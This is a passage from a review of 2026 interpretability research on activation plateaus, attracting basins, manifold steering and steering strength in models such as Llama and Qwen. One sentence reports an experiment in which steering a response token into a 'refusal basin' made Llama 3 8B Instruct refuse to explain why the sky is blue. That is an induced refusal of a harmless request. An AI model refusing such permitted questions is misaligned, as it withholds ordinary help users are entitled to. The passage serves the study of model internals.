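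The argument against p = 2 is strongest when there are more features than dimensions, but Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim tested only 33 contrastive directions in a space with thousands of dimensions. They found that the model favors these directions over their mixtures. It is still unknown whether it does so for more directions than it has dimensions. They acknowledge that they can't directly show computation in superposition, and argue only that it would require the kind of preference they found.

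Even a quadratic response can produce a small bulge. Suppose two directions are equally sensitive and their effects on the late activation have a cosine of −0.09. An even mixture then produces only 91% of the squared response of either direction alone, so it must be 5% longer to have the same effect, just as with p = 2.3. If the cosine were positive, the mixture would break the plateau at a shorter length than either direction would.

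Positive and negative cosines should be about equally common for the random controls, but not necessarily for the contrastive directions, because the sign of each depends on which side of the contrast the experimenter subtracts. There is no obvious reason for most of the 318 pairs to have opposing effects, but reversing one direction in each pair would test whether they do. In the response model, this reversal leaves the exponent unchanged because only the absolute value of each projection counts. In the quadratic case, it turns the outward bulge into an inward one. The published mixing angles run from 0 to 90 degrees, so they cover only one combination of signs for each pair.

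Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim discuss two other explanations. One is that plateaus are a form of learned robustness unrelated to correcting interference, much as Lawrence Chan argued in 2024. They point out that the difference between candidate features and controls would remain even if this were true. Learned robustness alone explains why the output is stable, but not why the model would respond more to a concept than to a mixture of two concepts.

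The other possibility is that real activations lie on a manifold, a curved surface with fewer dimensions than the whole space, and that later layers return perturbed activations to it. The model might then suppress a perturbation because it leads away from the manifold, without using any fixed feature directions. In the simplest version of this explanation, mixtures of incompatible concepts should be suppressed more than mixtures that are common in text. But the exponent for wealth and gender was 2.40, even though texts about poor women are common. One pair isn't enough to reject the explanation, but comparing compatible and incompatible pairs would help test it.

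### Using the exponent to find features

If features have high exponents, researchers might find them without labeled prompts by searching for directions that maximize the exponent p. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim tried this and found directions with high exponents that didn't otherwise behave like features. They tentatively concluded that an exponent above 2 is necessary for a feature but not sufficient. They haven't published these experiments in detail, so it is hard to tell how common such false positives are.

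A later test raised doubts about the "necessary" part as well. Ferreira da Silva applied the method to the J-lens at the suggestion of the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda. The J-lens, a technique from Anthropic, assigns a direction to each token and is meant to reveal intermediate results that a model holds in a kind of working memory. *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* (2026) found the evidence for this working memory compelling and reproduced the core claims in Qwen3.6-27B, the model Ferreira da Silva used.

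He perturbed layer 36 of 64 and tested 100 pairs of directions for Chinese words. He found no sign that these directions are privileged over their mixtures, while contrastive directions again had exponents above 2. Only one pair of directions for English words had a cosine below 0.1, so he raised the limit to 0.25, which allows more distortion when the directions are made perpendicular.

This result could mean that the J-lens gives useful directions that aren't the model's own features, or that the exponent misses some features. Ferreira da Silva lowered his confidence in both methods. No other group appears to have repeated the measurement of p, so the evidence for and against p as a test of features still comes mainly from the researchers who developed it.

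## October 2026: attracting basins around real activations

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim had to choose directions that might be features before they could measure the exponent p. In October 2026, Finlayson and colleagues, from the interpretability company Goodfire and several universities, instead examined how a few layers of a model deform the space around an activation. They suspected that the layers funnel activations toward regions from which the model can continue a text coherently. This would explain why models usually still write coherent text after an experimenter adds a steering vector.

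An attracting basin is a region whose points move closer together, relative to points in the surrounding space, as they pass through the layers.

### Sending a circle through the layers

The probe is a circle of activations that all have the same length:

γ(θ) = |x| (cos θ x̂ + sin θ u)

Here x is the activation of interest, x̂ is x divided by its length, and u is a unit vector perpendicular to x. The circle starts at x, points in the direction u at 90 degrees and reaches −x at 180 degrees. It is the rotation from the plateau experiments, continued all the way around. Passing every point through a block f of one or more layers gives a closed curve η(θ) = f(γ(θ)).

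Finlayson and colleagues record two properties of this curve:

norm growth: |η(θ)| / |x|

speed: |η′(θ)|

Norm growth shows whether the layers lengthen or shorten the activation, and speed measures how far the output moves for a small turn of the input. By the chain rule, speed equals |x| |Jt|, where J is the block's Jacobian and t is the unit vector along the circle at that point. Since the input moves at a constant rate, any variation in speed comes from the layers. Shinkle and Heimersheim had recommended measures like speed in place of the Frobenius norm.

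Straight paths worked less well in preliminary tests. In models that normalize each layer's update, the update is tiny compared with an activation of very large norm, so the block does little more than add a constant vector far out on the path.

The models were Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3 8B Instruct, OLMo 3 7B and Qwen 3 8B, and the real activations came from random positions in two large text collections. In some experiments, Finlayson and colleagues removed the context so that attention could use only the current token and the beginning-of-text marker. This isolates the MLPs, which are mainly responsible for creating plateaus. They kept the marker because Llama in particular relies on the first position, and the activation of a token left alone there can have an extremely large norm. Their main norm-growth profiles come from runs without context, but profiles with context look similar.

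### Real and synthetic activations

For comparison, they made three kinds of synthetic activation:

| Kind | Construction | What it has in common with real activations |
|---|---|---|
| Norm-matched | A random direction with a random length | Mean and variance of the lengths |
| Shuffled | Each coordinate comes from a randomly chosen real activation | Mean and variance of each coordinate |
| Gaussian | A random draw from a normal distribution | Mean and covariance |

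The Gaussian activations are the same as the covariance-matched ones in the GPT-2 experiments.

At most layers, a real activation lies in a region of modest norm growth, and growth is much higher further around the circle. At several layers, the activation also sits on a small local peak within this region. Norm-matched activations lie outside the region. Shuffled and Gaussian activations lie inside it but not on a peak, except for a very small peak in Qwen.

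To quantify the difference, Finlayson and colleagues scored each activation by the norm growth at the activation itself, ignoring the shape of the peak. They report the AUROC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen real activation scores higher than a randomly chosen synthetic one. An AUROC of 0.5 means the score is no better than chance, and 1 means it separates the two groups perfectly.

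For Gaussian activations, the result depended heavily on the layer:

| Model | Highest AUROC | Lowest AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.983 (layer 18) | 0.555 (layer 31) |
| OLMo 3 7B | 0.997 (layer 21) | 0.618 (layer 1) |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.965 (layer 26) | 0.478 (layer 36) |

Shuffled activations were easier to recognize, with an AUROC of at least 0.990 at the best layer of each model.

The synthetic activations often became shorter, whereas real ones normally grow from layer to layer. If a block adds an update Δ to x, the new squared length is |x|² + 2x·Δ + |Δ|². This is smaller than |x|² only if the cosine between x and Δ is below −|Δ| / (2|x|). For an update 30% as long as the activation, the cosine must be below −0.15. Two random vectors in Llama's 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.01 in absolute value, so this hardly ever happens by chance, and the layers must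 be adding updates that point against the activation.

Differences in length might still explain some of the separation. Gaussian activations have the same mean squared length as real ones, but not the same distribution of lengths. If a few very long activations raise that mean, most real activations are shorter than most Gaussian ones, and an update of a given size lengthens a short vector by a larger percentage. Length can't explain the shrinking, because extra length only brings the growth closer to 1, or the missing peak, because all points on a circle have the same length.

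### Barriers between real activations

The speed is also low around a real activation, with peaks about 90 degrees away on either side. But the speed at the activation doesn't distinguish real activations from synthetic ones, and after a single layer even their full speed profiles look alike, so a region of low speed isn't a sign that an activation came from text.

Real and synthetic activations differ when the circle passes through two of them and the block contains several layers, such as layers 16 to 19 in Llama. Between two real activations, the speed rises to a barrier and then falls. Two synthetic activations generally lie in one shared region of low speed. Finlayson and colleagues scored 128 new pairs of real activations by the height of the barrier, with 0 for pairs in a shared region. This score distinguished real pairs from Gaussian pairs with an AUROC of 0.938 for Qwen, 0.963 for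 Llama and 0.984 for OLMo, and from shuffled pairs with an AUROC between 0.980 and 0.996.

Distance is unlikely to explain this. The mean squared distance between two independent activations depends only on their covariance, so it is the same for real and Gaussian pairs.

Basins and plateaus are closely related. The output can't move further from its starting point than the length of the curve it has traveled:

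|η(θ) − η(0)| ≤ ∫₀^θ |η′(t)| dt

If the speed is low around an activation, the L2 distance stays small and the response curve has a plateau. A barrier makes the curve steep if the output is moving away from its starting point there. Suppose a path covers 90 degrees and the speed is 1 per degree, except at a 10-degree barrier in the middle, where it is 10 per degree. If the output moves in a straight line, more than half of the total change happens in a ninth of the path. Janiak and colleagues found this pattern between stable regions. Without a barrier, the change is spread more evenly, which may be why the plateaus around covariance-matched activations in GPT-2 were weak.

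However, the two aren't identical. A curve can move quickly while staying at about the same distance from its start, so a plateau doesn't guarantee low speed. The barriers also describe what a few middle layers do, while most plateau experiments measured the effect of all the remaining layers.

The barriers also show how noise can match the mean and covariance of real activations without matching their distribution. Suppose that along some direction, half of real activations have a value close to −1 and the other half close to 1. Their mean is 0 and their variance is about 1. A normal distribution with the same mean and variance puts 38% of its samples between −0.5 and 0.5, where there are no real activations. If real activations form many such clusters, a Gaussian activation will often land between them.

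Covariance-matched vectors are therefore poor substitutes for real activations as starting points or targets, much like the sums of SAE latents that Giglemiani and colleagues tested. Covariance-matched vectors are still useful for choosing the direction of small steps, but for large steps the clusters may matter too.

### Does compression correct errors?

The speed measures compression relative to the surroundings, so a perturbation inside a basin can still grow. Suppose a perturbation has a length of 10 and the nearest activation with a different meaning is 40 away. After a few layers, the perturbation might have grown to 15 and that distance to 120. The perturbation is then 12.5% of the distance instead of 25%, which makes it easier for later layers to tell the two activations apart.

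Whether this counts as error correction depends on what the layers compress. In the theory of computation in superposition, the layers should remove interference and keep the features. A basin that compresses every small difference would also weaken those that carry information. Finlayson and colleagues didn't compare how much the layers compress features and interference, so their results support robustness in general more than the theory's mechanism.

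The researchers found some evidence that unnatural activations become more natural as they pass through the model. They inserted synthetic activations at various layers of Llama and tracked them through the remaining layers. The norm growth of these activations gradually approached that of real ones. In one example, a norm-matched activation moved almost immediately into a low-growth region, and a shuffled one eventually reached a local peak.

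Finlayson and colleagues interpret this as distributed error correction. A simpler possibility is that the updates the layers add come to outweigh the inserted vector, which would make the activation look more natural even if no layer removed any of that vector. Similar growth in the last layers is also weak evidence for error correction, because at layer 31 of Llama even newly inserted Gaussian activations are hard to distinguish from real ones.

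A synthetic activation also has no correct value for the layers to restore. A stricter test would perturb a real activation and measure whether it returns to its own basin instead of a neighboring one. The plateau experiments did something similar by checking that the output stays the same.

Other researchers use the same words for processes that unfold over many tokens. Liang, Miikkulainen and Fiete (2026), in *Attractor Geometry of Transformer Memory*, describe learned facts as attractor basins in a model's hidden states as it generates text. In an example from *Endogenous Steering Resistance in Language Models* (2026), Llama-3.3-70B was steered toward the topic of body positions while answering a probability question. It started off topic, then returned to the question. Such a recovery is visible in the text, and compression between layers needn't be the cause.

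### Steering from one basin to another

If real activations lie in separate basins, a steering vector may work by moving an activation from one basin into another. A vector that is too short would leave the activation in its original basin, and one that is too long might move it past the target basin.

The main test was steering Llama 3.1 8B from English to Chinese, because the script of the next token usually shows whether the steering worked. The steering direction was the average layer-16 activation for Chinese Wikipedia articles minus the average for English ones. Finlayson and colleagues consistently found two basins along this direction. With the context removed, the model produced English tokens from one and Chinese tokens from the other. When they added a direction for Greek, a third basin appeared, and the English basin was the largest of the three.

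They then chose the steering strength separately for each token:

- They measured the speed along the circle from the activation in the steering direction and located the basin in which the activation started.
- They moved the activation to the deepest speed minimum in the steering direction, up to a maximum strength.
- If there was no second minimum in that direction but there was one in the opposite direction, they didn't steer, because the activation was often already in the Chinese basin.
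- If there was no second minimum in either direction, they used a fixed strength. This happened for fewer than 0.5% of tokens.

The comparison included the unscaled difference between the averages, a fixed strength tuned on 1,000 English Wikipedia activations, and an "oracle" that tries different strengths on each token and picks the best. The table shows how often the model's most likely next token was Chinese or clearly not Chinese. The remaining predictions were tokens, such as punctuation, that don't belong to one language. The results cover 10,000 tokens of general web text rather than the Wikipedia text used for tuning.

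| Strength | Not Chinese | Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| Untuned | 18.7% | 58.6% |
| Tuned | 8.2% | 74.8% |
| Adaptive | 6.6% | 77.9% |
| Oracle | 3.9% | 82.4% |

Most of the improvement over the untuned vector comes from ordinary tuning. On web text, the adaptive method closes 37% of the remaining gap in non-Chinese output between the tuned strength and the oracle. On new Wikipedia text, it closes only about 9%, with 10.6% non-Chinese output compared with 11.2% for the tuned strength. Finlayson and colleagues report that all the differences are statistically significant. The larger gain on web text suggests that information from the basins carries over to new kinds of text better than a single tuned strength does.

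They conclude that the basins "play an active role in neural computation". The experiment supports a weaker claim, that the speed profile helps predict which strength will work for a given token, because all the methods add the same vector and differ only in its strength. It doesn't show that the compression causes the change of language.

For example, the speed minimum might lie where the activation is about as far along the steering direction as a typical Chinese activation. A rule that moves every activation to that point would also vary the steering strength from token to token, but the comparison doesn't include such a rule. One could test the role of compression directly by weakening it in layers 16 to 19 while moving the activation to the same point.

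The measurements also cover only one token at a time, and any Chinese token counts as a success, whether or not it fits the text. In a separate demonstration, moving only the first response token of Llama 3 8B Instruct into a "refusal basin" made the model refuse to explain why the sky is blue.

### Basins and the data manifold

No other group appears to have repeated these experiments yet. But several papers from earlier in 2026 use a data manifold, the curved surface of real activations, to explain the effects of steering. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim had considered this manifold as an alternative explanation of plateaus.

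The most detailed evidence for a manifold comes from *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues, 2026). Several of the researchers, including Wurgaft, also worked on the basin paper. The team asked Llama 3.1 8B questions such as which day comes four days after Monday, and averaged the layer-28 activations for each answer. The seven averages formed a loop in the order of the week, and they fitted a smooth curve through them.

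They then moved the activation from one day to another in 50 steps. Along the curve, the probability passed smoothly through the days in between. Along a straight line, it jumped between days that aren't neighbors, and near the middle, unrelated tokens sometimes became more likely than any single day. Across four tasks, outputs on the straight path were on average 2.8 times as far from the model's natural outputs as those on the curve, by the paper's measure.

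Wurgaft and colleagues also worked backward from the natural sequence of outputs, searching for activations that would produce it. The resulting paths looked more like the fitted curve than like a straight line. For weekdays, the curve accounted for 77% of the variation by their measure, compared with 42% for a straight line.

We would also expect the jumps on the straight path if there were basins with barriers between them. However, layers can pull activations toward a manifold without creating separate basins. Suppose that real activations lie on a line, and each layer halves an activation's distance from the line without moving it along the line. The layers then shrink perturbations away from the line, but no barriers separate the points on it. With separate basins, the layers would also pull activations along the line toward particular points.

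Measuring the speed along the loop of weekdays would help decide between the two ideas. The smooth transitions suggest no strong barriers between neighboring days, but the intervention came near the end of a 32-layer model, and plateaus usually need many layers to develop. Both ideas may be right at different scales. Finlayson and colleagues expect that activations for the same token in slightly different contexts may lie on a manifold, which could fit inside a single basin.

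It is also uncertain whether a smooth manifold exists. In *Riemannian-Manifold Steering*, Oozeer, Raval and colleagues (2026) developed a method that follows a learned curved geometry, but they explicitly don't claim that real activations form a smooth surface. They describe their data, a few hundred facts with about 21 paraphrases each, as "finite and clustered", and clusters fit basins at least as well as they fit a manifold.

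The two ideas also make different predictions about stronger steering. *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) reports that straight-line steering tends to push predictions away from the intended distribution, while following the fitted manifold keeps them closer to it. Similarly, *Why Steering Works* (2026) assumes in its model of steering that larger interventions generally move the activation further from the manifold and make the output less reliable. If basins are separate, however, the output should become reliable again once the activation reaches the next basin. The English and Chinese basins partly fit this prediction, but the experiment measured only the language of the next token, not the quality of the text.

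Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026) prove in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* that, under common assumptions, a steered activation almost surely doesn't match the activation for any prompt. Because prompt length is limited, a model can read only finitely many prompts. Their activations are therefore isolated points in a continuous space, and adding a vector to one of them almost never lands exactly on another. This is consistent with the basin account, because a basin is a region, and a steered activation can enter it without exactly matching a real one.

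The experiments by Mishra and colleagues are more of a challenge. In three models with up to about one billion parameters, they searched for the tokens whose activations were closest to the steered ones. They mostly recovered the original prompt, even at high steering strengths, so the steered activations had not moved close to those of a different prompt, at least among prompts of the same length. But the search measured distance at the steered layer, while a basin depends on what later layers do. One could settle this by checking whether steered activations move closer to real ones of the intended kind in later layers.

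A steering vector may also do something other than what its name suggests. In *The Answer-Basin Representation Hypothesis*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) use "basin" to mean the set of continuations that lead to the same answer, not a region of activation space. They propose that vectors meant to represent correctness or safety mainly favor answers that the model already considers more likely. If one answer has a probability of 60% and another 30%, such a vector should raise the ratio of the first to the second above 2, whichever answer is correct.

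In Gemma-3-4B, a vector built to favor correct answers did so when the correct answer was initially more likely, but favored the wrong answer when that one was more likely. Strengthening the likelier output can't fully explain steering between languages, since English text normally continues in English and the vector made Chinese more likely. But this effect matters for concepts such as refusal, because if two basins lie along a refusal direction, they might reflect which response was already likely. The basin account therefore needs testing on requests where steering is meant to produce the initially less likely response.
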